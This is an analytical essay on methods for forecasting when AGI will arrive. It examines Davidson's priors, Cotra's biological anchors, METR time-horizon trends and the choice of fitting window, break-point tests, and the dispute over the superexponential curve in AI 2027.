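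Davidson says he sometimes used judgements about what final probability was reasonable to constrain the inputs, aiming for "reflective equilibrium" between the two. Changing an input after seeing the output seems to undermine the claim that the result is a prior, though how much depends on which output he was looking at.

Rejecting Laplace's rule because it implies a 91% chance of AGI by 1966 is harmless, since someone at Dartmouth in 1956 could have made the same judgement without any information the prior is supposed to exclude. They could also have asked how much 50 years of failure should change one's mind.

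A forecaster in 2021 who estimates the probability of AGI by 2036, however, can't forget GPT-3. If GPT-3 affects what they find reasonable, it also affects the first-trial probability they choose. That probability then already reflects some of the evidence that a reader is meant to add afterwards.

Knowing about past failures can also influence the choice of prior. In the discussion under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson accepted that his range might have been "influenced by my knowledge that we failed to develop AGI", which would make it too conservative. The possible size of this effect can be roughly estimated from the formula. If a forecaster without that knowledge would have chosen 1/100 for 1956, the yearly chance after 64 failures is 1/164, and the estimate for AGI by 2036 is 8.9%. A forecaster who unknowingly starts from 1/164 and then applies the 64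 failures again gets 1 − 227/243, or 6.6%.

An error of that size is smaller than the disagreement between the reference classes. The 8% is probably best read as one person's judgement in 2021, made more consistent by a formula. Nobody would have written it down in 1956. The formula is still useful because a reader who dislikes 1/300 can replace it and see how the result changes.

### What a prior is for

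Davidson meant the 8% as a starting point for updating on evidence about AI itself, so it can look badly out of date beside forecasts that put AGI around 2030. To take an invented figure, suppose a forecaster judges that the progress since 2020 was ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Starting from 8%, the odds go from 8:92 to 80:92, which is a probability of 47%. With the same evidence, a forecaster who started at 1% would reach only 9%, and one who started at 18% would reach 69%. So the prior still matters a great deal after strong evidence, and a forecaster who picks it after seeing the evidence can get almost any answer they like.

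Without evidence from the trend, the prior moves in the wrong direction as years pass without AGI. Davidson calculated that his central estimate for AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. In the simple version with 1/300, it falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, almost entirely because fewer years are left. The yearly chance only falls from 1/364 to 1/369. The person in isolation therefore became less confident of AGI by 2036 over the same five years in which many people who could watch the technology became more confident.

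Davidson acknowledges that the evidence he deliberately left out, about how close AI is to AGI and how quickly it is getting there, may be the most important. He also left for future work a test of the method on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter, so we can't tell from his report whether its probabilities are well calibrated.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra used some of that evidence. Her model estimates how much compute it would take to train an AGI and how fast the available effective compute is growing, then calculates when the supply will meet the requirement. In 2020 the starting point was GPT-3, which had taken about 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure compute) to train.

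Nobody knew the requirement, so she estimated it from biology. One anchor was all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Davidson, citing her draft, gives this as 10^41 FLOP, while Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10^45. Other anchors assumed an AI comparable to the human brain and varied how far ahead it had to plan, from seconds to years. Davidson borrowed the idea for his compute trials and also used the computation in one human upbringing, which is 10^15 operations a second for 30 years, or about 10^24 FLOP.

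Cotra averaged five such guesses, giving more weight to those she found more plausible, and got a median of around 2050. In 2022 she revised her own median to 2040.

Averaging over anchors reduces the effect of a mistake in any one of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors largely cancel, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. But every anchor relies on the same assumed growth in effective compute, so averaging can't correct a mistake in that assumption. A simplified version of the model with constant growth shows how the effects of these two mistakes differ. Its requirements are illustrative, except for the gap of about twelve orders of magnitude, which comes from Astral Codex Ten.

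| Effective compute needed, relative to GPT-3 | Years at 3.6-fold growth a year | Years at 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^7 times as much | 13 | 7 |
| 10^12 times as much | 22 | 12 |
| 10^17 times as much | 31 | 17 |

The middle row is an equal-weighted average of the three requirements on a logarithmic scale. That average may still be right if two of the requirements are wrong in opposite directions, but a wrong growth rate moves all three dates together, and moves the middle one by ten years.

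### The input that failed

The two growth rates in the table come from Astral Codex Ten, which compares what Cotra and Davidson expected with what Epoch AI later measured. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute. They left out the lengthening of training runs, which was a fairly small omission. They expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by 30% a year, but Epoch AI found that it tripled each year. On these figures, this was their large error, making up about three quarters of the total on a logarithmic scale.

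Cotra had relied mainly on one study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, or improving by roughly 70% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because she reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody has trained yet.

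So her judgement made the error worse by a little under a third, but most of the error was already in the data. As Astral Codex Ten explains, later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Even the tripling may be too low, since the Epoch AI essay on software progress mentioned earlier gives a best guess of tenfold a year.

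Davidson used OpenAI's same 44-fold figure to weigh compute against research. He reasoned that research had doubled once over those seven years while efficiency had doubled 5.5 times, so one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of compute. If efficiency had really tripled every year, it would have doubled 11 times. That correction brings AGI closer in Cotra's model, but in Davidson's it makes each doubling of compute count for less, which lowers his probability of AGI by 2036 from 13% to about 8% if spending rises to $100 billion. A forecaster who suspects that an input is too low therefore can't tell which way the forecast is wrong without checking how the model uses that input.

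Cotra had said she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", less than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed this at the time. He argued that the model seemed complicated but depended on one or two parameters, and that she had spent her effort on the wrong ones. He mainly had in mind Moore's law, the long fall in the price of compute, which turned out to matter less than he thought. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing about two years after the report, expected faster algorithmic progress and added that the model was overconfident because it treated quantities such as the growth in algorithmic efficiency as single values. A distribution over the growth rate would have spread the forecast across the columns of the table as well as the rows. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

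But she had published each growth rate separately, so Epoch AI's measurements could show which one was wrong. If she had only given an intuitive forecast of 2050, there would have been nothing to check until then.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method itself. As Astral Codex Ten describes his argument, he didn't trust the anchors, and he expected some change of paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. For example, nobody could build a working aeroplane in 1900 but people could in 1920, and a steady rate of improvement in efficiency doesn't describe that change. He also argued that even if deep learning would only succeed in the 2050s, people would probably find something better before then, so AGI should come sooner than Cotra's date.

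In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky granted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out but still found the method useful for setting bounds. That defence supports a claim such as "AGI probably won't need more compute than evolution used", but it gives less support to the median estimate, which is what most people quoted.

Astral Codex Ten's verdict is mixed. No new paradigm had replaced deep learning by 2026, and progress since 2020 came largely from more compute and from efficiency gains that can be expressed as a multiple of compute. The biggest surprise was that time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when models started using more compute to reason before answering. But Yudkowsky's conclusion that AGI would come before 2050 now looks right to most people in the debate, though they expect it to arrive by the route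 he thought less likely.

AGI hasn't arrived, which weakens all of these judgements. When Astral Codex Ten says that the corrected model gives 2030 and that this matches the current mood, it is comparing a forecast with other forecasts. The AI Futures Project does something similar in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which credits brain-based forecasting with a surprisingly good track record, citing Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010, then changed this to 2040 in 1999. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg predicted the late 2020s. The only one of those dates that has passed, 2010, was wrong. The others may well prove better than what most people were saying at the time, but so far only the growth rates have been properly tested.

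### Correcting Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023 Davidson published a takeoff model that kept Cotra's method for estimating the compute requirement and added the effect of AI on AI research. With his settings it predicted AGI in about 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and that the updated model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten reports a recalculation by John Crox that gives 2030.

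It would be easy to conclude that better data alone moved the date by ten years. *Takeoff speeds update*, which also arrives at about 2030, gives the steps separately:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The headline date of 2030 is an average over scenarios that range from 2026 to 2035. The growth rates were measured, but sources differ on how far off the earlier rates were. *Takeoff speeds update* says effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with an expected 2.5-fold, while Astral Codex Ten gives 10.7-fold and an expected 3.6-fold.

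The larger of the two changes rests on judgement. The recalculation assumes that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Its author gives a range of 1% to 10% and admits that this is hard to support with evidence. The recalculation puts those systems at about 10^27 effective FLOP and keeps Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% automation takes a million times more effective FLOP. These assumptions lower the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

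The exact percentage hardly matters. At 1% instead of 2.5%, the requirement would be 5 × 10^32, which adds less than five months at 12-fold growth. The decision to measure the remaining distance from current AI systems instead of from the brain is more important. This is reasonable, because nobody in 2020 could have observed what a system of this size would do. But it replaced the anchor after the trend was visible, and calling the result an update of the old model makes it sound more like a measurement than it is.

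### The horizon a milestone requires

The AI Futures Project goes further and doesn't use the brain as an anchor at all. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that benchmarks now give better evidence about the compute AGI needs, so its anchor is H*, the time horizon an Automated Coder would require, instead of a number of FLOP.

Forecasters who agree on nearly everything else can disagree widely about the time horizon an AI needs to fully automate coding. In the AI 2027 timelines model, one forecaster required a horizon of 10 years and another required 1.5 months. These thresholds differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings, which would take about 28 months if the horizon doubled every 4.5 months and 44 months if it doubled every seven. An error in the threshold therefore shifts the forecast more when progress is slower.

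The case for a short horizon is that long projects consist of shorter pieces. Astral Codex Ten notes that the average employee of an AI company may well stay less than a year, so a chain of workers who each cover a few months must be enough to do valuable research. It reports that the AI Futures team guessed AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to start improving itself in earnest.

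That seems to contradict the median of three years that Kokotajlo held in December 2025, before he cut it to one. The reason is probably that a horizon on METR's graph doesn't translate perfectly into real work, as Astral Codex Ten mentions in passing. A month of work at a company involves colleagues, unclear goals and a large existing codebase, which METR's tasks mostly leave out. An AI might therefore need a measured horizon of several years before it can be trusted with a month of real work. So a forecaster has to estimate both what length of real task matters and how the lengths of real tasks convert to horizons on METR's tasks. A single value for H* doesn't show which of these estimates the forecaster is unsure about.

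One compromise is to spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the horizon, from 1.5 months to 10 years. The midpoint on that scale is about 13 months, which is 3.2 doublings from either forecaster's figure, or 14 months of growth at the faster pace. The largest possible error within the range is therefore half what it would be if one forecaster's figure were used. The width of the forecast also shows the disagreement, which Cotra's fixed growth rates did not.

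Fixing the threshold before running the model stops a forecaster from adjusting it to get a date that looks right. The harm from fixing it at the wrong value depends on the direction of the mistake. Suppose a forecaster fixes H* at 1.5 months and the true value is 10 years. AIs will pass 1.5 months while the company still needs its human programmers, so the forecaster will know the threshold was too low a couple of years before coding is automated. (METR would first need longer tasks, since its current ones can't measure horizons that long.) If the forecaster fixes H* at 10 years and the true value is 1.5 months, the horizon will look far too short right up to the day coding is automated, which will come about 28 months earlier than they had planned for.

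## Choosing which stretch of history to fit

A regression calculates the doubling time in a time-horizon forecast, but the result depends on the start date, which the forecaster chooses. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which measured horizons on an enlarged set of tasks. By METR's estimates, the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024.

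Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on these tasks. The horizon must double 4.97 more times (log2(10,020/320)) to reach 167 hours, the work-month that Kwa and colleagues used as a milestone.

| Data used | Doubling time | Wait from November 2025 | Work-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 days | September 2027 |
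| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | February 2027 |

All three rows use the same starting value, threshold and exponential curve, so the start date alone accounts for the gap of nearly 18 months.

METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts the milestone between May 2027 and February 2028. Of the other two windows, one gives an earlier date than that range and the other a later one. METR calculates these intervals by resampling the tasks and the AI's attempts at them while keeping the start date fixed, so the intervals don't include the uncertainty about which start date to use.

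The starting value also depends on a choice of history. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and at the 2019–2025 pace the horizon would grow from there to a work-month by February 2029. Starting from Opus 4.5 at the same pace gives July 2028, because the horizon had doubled 2.4 times in nine months, compared with 1.4 times at the long-run pace. Combining the long-run pace with the newest model is coherent, but a forecaster who does so needs an argument for why the recent extra gains will last while the faster growth won't.

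Starting from the newest record-holder is also risky, because a model is more likely to set a record if its measurement happened to come out high. Kwa, writing for METR, said he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. That difference moves the milestone by 79 days at the fastest pace and 175 days at the slowest. Kwa considered the slope of the long-run trend more important than the horizon of any single model.

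### The case for a long window

Averaging over more history reduces noise. If errors in the measured horizons are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of a fitted slope is

SE = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where tᵢ is the release date of each model and t̄ is the average date. Dates far from the average add the most to the sum, so a long window helps even more than its number of models suggests. If models come out at a steady rate, a window three times as long has a standard error about five times smaller.

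Suppose σ is half a doubling, which roughly matches the factor of two in each direction that Kwa describes as typical of METR's error bars. Eight models spread evenly over two years would then give a 95% range of about 79 to 102 days around the since-2024 figure, and fourteen models over seven years would give 184 to 210 days around the since-2019 figure. The short window is much less precise in relative terms, but the two ranges are far apart, so independent measurement errors can't explain the whole difference between the windows.

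They can still make a short window misleading. The next table connects each of five earlier models directly to Opus 4.5, using METR's time horizons from the new tasks.

| Starting model | Horizon | Doubling time up to Opus 4.5 | Work-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 151 days | December 2027 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 116 days | June 2027 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 113 days | June 2027 |
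| o3, April 2025 | 121 minutes | 158 days | January 2028 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes | 188 days | June 2028 |

A regression also uses the models between the endpoints, so the choice of starting model affects it less, but still matters. The two versions of GPT-4 had almost the same horizon, so starting from the later one removes eight months of almost no growth and shortens the estimated doubling time by 35 days. METR's since-2024 window also begins just after this period. Starting from an unusually good model such as o3 lengthens the estimated doubling time.

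A long window also gives some protection against systematic errors. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Kwa passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in those estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. If the error doubled the newest horizons, correcting it would remove one doubling from the end of the trend. The doubling time since 2024 would then rise from 89 days to about 102, and the doubling time since 2019 would rise proportionally less, from 197 days to about 215.

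The long window, which starts in 2019, has a weakness in its early data. Its first three points, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, come from the old measurements, because METR didn't retest any model from before 2023 on the new tasks. Kwa argues that the slope comes out much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, but that is only roughly true. A line straight from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 would have a doubling time of about 145 days with the half-second horizon and 175 with the three-second one, though a regression through all the models would change less.

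### The case for a short window

Averaging over more years helps only if the process behind the trend stayed the same. If AI companies began training models in a new way in 2024, data from earlier years reflect a method they no longer use, and including those data makes the estimate precise but wrong.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the most direct evidence for such a change. It fits eight kinds of trend to earlier data on four measures of capability and checks how well each predicts later results. On three of the measures, including METR's horizons, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and to all other models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

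The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have concentrated it on tasks unlike WeirdML's. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

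The argument for fitting a short window is fairly good for forecasts about METR's own tasks, but weaker for forecasts of when AI will do a whole job, much of which nobody can score automatically.

A regression over a short window also fits the one-off jump as faster growth, because a straight line can't represent a jump. If a jump of height J falls in the middle of a window of length L, it adds about 1.5 × J/L to the fitted slope. The window from January 2024 to November 2025 is 1.9 years long, so a jump of one doubling in the middle adds about 0.8 doublings a year. Without it, the fitted growth would be 3.3 doublings a year instead of 4.1, and the doubling time would be 110 days instead of 89. The forecast date for the work-month would then move from February to May 2027.

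A forecaster who can't decide between the windows can give both dates with a probability for each, which is more honest than averaging them. If the fast trend and the long-run trend seem equally likely to continue, the average is November 2027, which neither trend predicts. Giving both dates also lets a planner see that things may happen well before the average.

### Testing for a break found in the data

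People who say that the trend changed in 2024 usually saw the change before they chose the date. A line with a bend placed wherever it fits best will always fit the data at least as well as a straight line, even if the apparent change is only noise. A test for a change in trend therefore has to account for the search for the best date.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for a change in the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitting two connected straight lines for each, and chose the date with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

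To decide whether the bend was worth having, Epoch AI compared this fit with a single straight line on two standard criteria:

AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of fitted parameters. Lower scores are better, so each additional parameter has to reduce the error enough to offset the penalty for adding it. The straight line has two parameters, and Epoch AI counted four for the bent line because it included the break date as well as the additional slope. The bent line still scored better, with an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. Epoch AI converts the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence for the break.

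The AIC scores imply that the bend cut the squared error by about 42%. If Epoch AI had chosen April 2024 as the date of the bend in advance, an ordinary F-test on that improvement would give a p-value of about 0.007. Counting the date as one more fitted parameter raises the p-value to about 0.03.

Even 0.03 is probably too favourable. If there was no break, there is no true break date to estimate, and the usual formulas are no longer exact. The 17 points are also successive records, so they aren't independent. A better test would simulate thousands of histories that follow a straight line with the same amount of scatter, run the full search for a break date on each, and count how often it finds an improvement as large as the real one. Epoch AI instead drew 2,000 new samples from its actual data. The bent line scored better than the straight one in 90% of them on AIC and about 80% on BIC,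 which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one or two models. But the samples came from data that already bend, so they can't show how often a straight trend would look bent by chance.

The date of the break is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for it runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and its interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Applied to METR's time horizons, the same method finds a break in October 2024, with a speed-up of only 40%. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the start of the faster METR trend in February or March 2024. A forecaster who begins the window "at the break" therefore has well over a year of start dates to choose from.

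Taking the date from an outside event avoids the search. In a later analysis, Epoch AI split its index at September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. The best score rose by 14 points a year from then on, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But the forecaster has to choose which event to use, and may try several. The LessWrong post considers reinforcement learning from human feedback, which arrived too early, in 2022. It finds that reasoning models fit better but came several months too late, since several non-reasoning models were already on the faster trend. September 2024 is just outside Epoch AI's interval for the break in its index.

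Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with smooth exponential growth in the index. It acknowledges in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that looking for one breakpoint is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more continuous. If so, April 2024 is only the point where two straight lines best approximate a curve, and a forecaster who extends the second line will underestimate future progress.

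An informal way to tell a clean break from a smooth acceleration is to keep moving the start of the window later. After a clean break, the doubling time should level off, whereas in a smooth acceleration it should keep getting shorter. In the table of individual models above, it rises from 113 days to 158 and then 188 as the start moves through 2025. That fits neither pattern, and with windows of under a year, the rise is probably mostly noise.

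### When METR's past results change

METR revised its measurements twice in early 2026, and both revisions changed the trend that earlier models appeared to follow.

The January release enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53, more than doubling the number that take people at least eight hours. It retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Estimates tended to fall for the older models and rise for the newer ones. The estimate for GPT-4's March 2023 version fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214.

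None of these AIs had changed, but the trend between them was now steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. On the old measurements, the trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024 put the work-month horizon in August 2028, March 2028 and June 2027. The revision brought those dates forward by less than a month, more than six months and about four months, respectively.

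METR says the new doubling times lie within its old confidence intervals, but that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the intervals describe the results an entirely new set of tasks might give, and the two suites share most of their tasks. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this explained only a small part of the difference. It thinks the difference arose because the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, since it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. The new suite therefore measures a slightly different quantity, although METR considers it an improvement.

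The other revision, on 3 March 2026, fixed a mistake in METR's software. The software had penalised steepness when fitting each model's logistic curve, which made all the curves too shallow. METR explained later that month that this tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, making growth look faster than it was. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

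A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If Opus 4.5's estimate had fallen that much and the trend since 2024 had flattened to match, the doubling time would have risen to about 92 days and the projected date for reaching a work-month would have moved from February to late March 2027. That shift is smaller than the effect of choosing a different window, but the projections in the first table all use figures from before the correction.

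The trend also depends on which tasks are in the suite. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and leaving out the public ones changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10% for most models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon drops by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model scored high on a few public machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those problems, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. Leaving out the public tasks would still delay a projection that starts from Opus 4.6 by about two months at the pace since 2024, or nearly five months at the pace since 2019.

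METR tried several other reasonable changes to its analysis, and most of them also lowered the newest 50% horizons, though usually within its wide confidence intervals. These changes tend to affect the most capable models most, because the suite has few tasks long enough to constrain their curves, and a trend fitted to a short window gives those models the most weight.

### Naming the data version

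Forecasters should therefore state which version of the historical data they use. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5, the doubling time is 188 days on the old tasks and 148 on the new ones. Someone who takes one model's horizon from each suite gets 165 days, which matches neither. This mistake is easy to make because METR offers both versions side by side on its tracker.

The version also matters when someone checks the forecast. A prediction that the record horizon will pass 20 hours by a certain date could come true on one suite and fail on another, and the forecaster could then pick the suite that made the prediction look right. Forecasters can prevent this by naming the suite, the download date and the models included. Readers can then also tell whether a forecast was revised because of new AI systems or new measurements of old ones.

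Recent data don't settle the choice of window. As of August 2026, the tracker's latest addition was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on 8 May along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon. The website Globaia cites a METR assessment from November 2026 that estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, but the latest horizon the site lists is still about 17 hours, from April. That assessment used a version of the Capabilities Index, so it can't extend METR's horizon series.

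### Letting a rule choose the window

If no window is obviously right, the forecaster can at least keep the result from influencing the choice of window. Zhu (2026) did this in *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of AI service prices adjusted for quality. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, but buyers care more about the price of a finished task, which is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens used. Reasoning models use many tokens, so the price of a task can rise while the price of a token falls.

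Zhu estimates the change in price at constant quality within a window of several months, keeps only the change between the last two months, then moves the window forward a month and repeats. Longer windows give steadier estimates but leave more months at the start without one. Zhu had 31 months of token prices but only 17 months of data on tasks, and so set a rule in advance to use the longest window that would leave at least 12 months with values in both series. That window was seven months.

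In that window, the token price fell by about 40% a year, while the price of a task rose by about 60%, according to the best estimate. With a 13-month window, however, the task price falls faster than the token price. Zhu reports this result but doesn't treat it as evidence, because a window that long leaves only five monthly changes to measure.

The rule didn't make the data any more informative. The 95% interval for the task price runs from a fall of 36% a year to a fourfold rise, so in the body of the paper Zhu claims only that the two prices moved differently. Even the interval for that difference barely excludes zero, and it includes zero under two simpler ways of calculating it. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the price per task "stopped falling", which is true of the best estimate but not of the whole interval.

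Zhu also had to choose a number for the rule. If the rule had required five monthly changes instead of 12 shared values, it would have selected the 13-month window, which gives the opposite result. But the requirement concerns the amount of data, and Zhu set it without using the result. Readers can also see both windows and decide whether they would have chosen a different requirement.

A METR forecaster could adopt a similar rule, such as using the shortest window in which the confidence interval for the doubling time stays within 25% of the estimate. The since-2023 window meets this rule's 25% limit, since its interval runs from 18% below the estimate to 23% above it. METR's January table gives no interval for the since-2024 window, so the forecaster would have to calculate one before using that window.

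A rolling window of fixed length is simpler, but it can change the forecast just by dropping old data. With a three-year window updated each January, the data start in 2023 for the 2026 forecast and in 2024 for the 2027 forecast. On METR's January 2026 figures, moving the start from 2023 to 2024 shortens the doubling time from 131 days to 89, because the slow months of 2023 drop out. The 2027 forecast could then make it look as if AI progress had sped up over the past year, even if METR had measured no new models.

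## Choosing the shape of the curve and the number of free parameters

A forecaster with a good rule for choosing the window still has to decide what kind of curve to fit. The work-month dates in the previous section all assume an exponential. AI 2027's timelines model gave about equal weight to an exponential and a superexponential curve. The two are hard to tell apart over a few doublings, but they diverge over the range the forecast had to cover, from tasks of 15 minutes to tasks of months or years.

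### The curve in AI 2027

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Its two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each got a median of 2027 by extending METR's time horizon trend. They started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each put roughly 40% probability on an exponential and 40% on a curve in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

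The write-up described this second curve only in words. In June 2025 titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out its equation. (titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist.) Let T0 be the first doubling time and a the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. The time taken by n doublings is a geometric series:

t = T0 + T0(1 − a) + T0(1 − a)² + … = T0 × (1 − (1 − a)^n)/a

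Solving for n gives the number of doublings after time t, and the horizon follows from it:

n = ln(1 − a × t/T0) / ln(1 − a)

H(t) = H0 × 2^n

The doublings keep getting shorter, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. The horizon becomes infinite at t = T0/a. For T0 = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, that is 45 months, or around the start of 2029. After that, the formula is undefined because it takes the logarithm of a negative number.

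The next table shows how many months the curve takes to go from a 15-minute horizon to each forecaster's threshold for a superhuman coder, before accounting for AI speeding up AI research.

| Reduction per doubling (a) | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

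The disagreement about the threshold shifts the forecast by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by less than eight on a superexponential curve with a = 10%. The superexponential curve therefore makes the hardest judgement in the simple model matter much less, but it adds a parameter, a, that nobody has measured. The forecasters gave an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months for T0 and no interval for a, though halving a delays the date when the curve reaches infinity exactly as much as doubling T0 does.

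The date when the curve goes to infinity does not depend on H0, the starting horizon. titotal pointed out that a curve starting at a nanosecond would still go to infinity before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

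### titotal's case against it

As titotal accepted, none of this proves the curve wrong, because an equation that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years. But a forecaster who picks such an unusual curve should have strong data or a strong argument for it, and according to titotal, AI 2027 had neither.

To show how little the 11 data points constrain the forecast, titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three parameters. One was the superexponential above, which fitted best with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 4.6 months and an 8.4% reduction in doubling time after each doubling. The other curve accelerates more slowly. Both fitted the points closely and almost equally well, but the first predicts an infinite horizon by 2030, while the second predicts a horizon of a few months.

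This happens because smooth curves look alike over a short enough stretch. Near the starting date, the superexponential is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic plot, with a slight upward bend. Almost any curve with an adjustable slope and bend can match it there. The superexponential goes to infinity because of how the bend grows, and 11 noisy points contain hardly any information about that growth.

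The range is even wider if forecasters can explain away some inconvenient data points. titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and endorsed none. Five reached Jurkovic's threshold at dates from mid-2026 to 2031, and the sixth levelled off before reaching it.

The write-up's arguments for the curve also looked weak. One argument was that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. titotal replied that this would make progress look faster than it was, so correcting for it would slow the trend, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another was that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. That matches a = 10%, since each step is about six doublings and 0.9^6 is 0.53. But titotal doubted the premise, because an AI can learn from far more worked examples of short tasks than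 of long ones.

The most damaging objection came from running the model backwards. If its equations describe how AI progresses, they should roughly reproduce the horizons METR had already measured. The median superexponential curve, with AI's effect on research included, didn't match them at all. The model also implied that research in 2022 ran at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI, but Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

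### The authors' reply

The AI 2027 team paid titotal $500 for pointing out the mistakes and replied at length in late 2025. They agreed that many curves fit the past and that the apparent speed-up of 2024–2025 was weak evidence for a superexponential. Their reasons for favoring one were mainly conceptual, and after more thought they decided they should have given it more weight than Lifland's original 45%.

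Their main argument starts from the definition of a horizon, which measures a task by how long it takes a person. An AI better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length that people can do, so its horizon would be infinite. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to grow from minutes to infinity over a finite increase in compute, which an exponential can't do.

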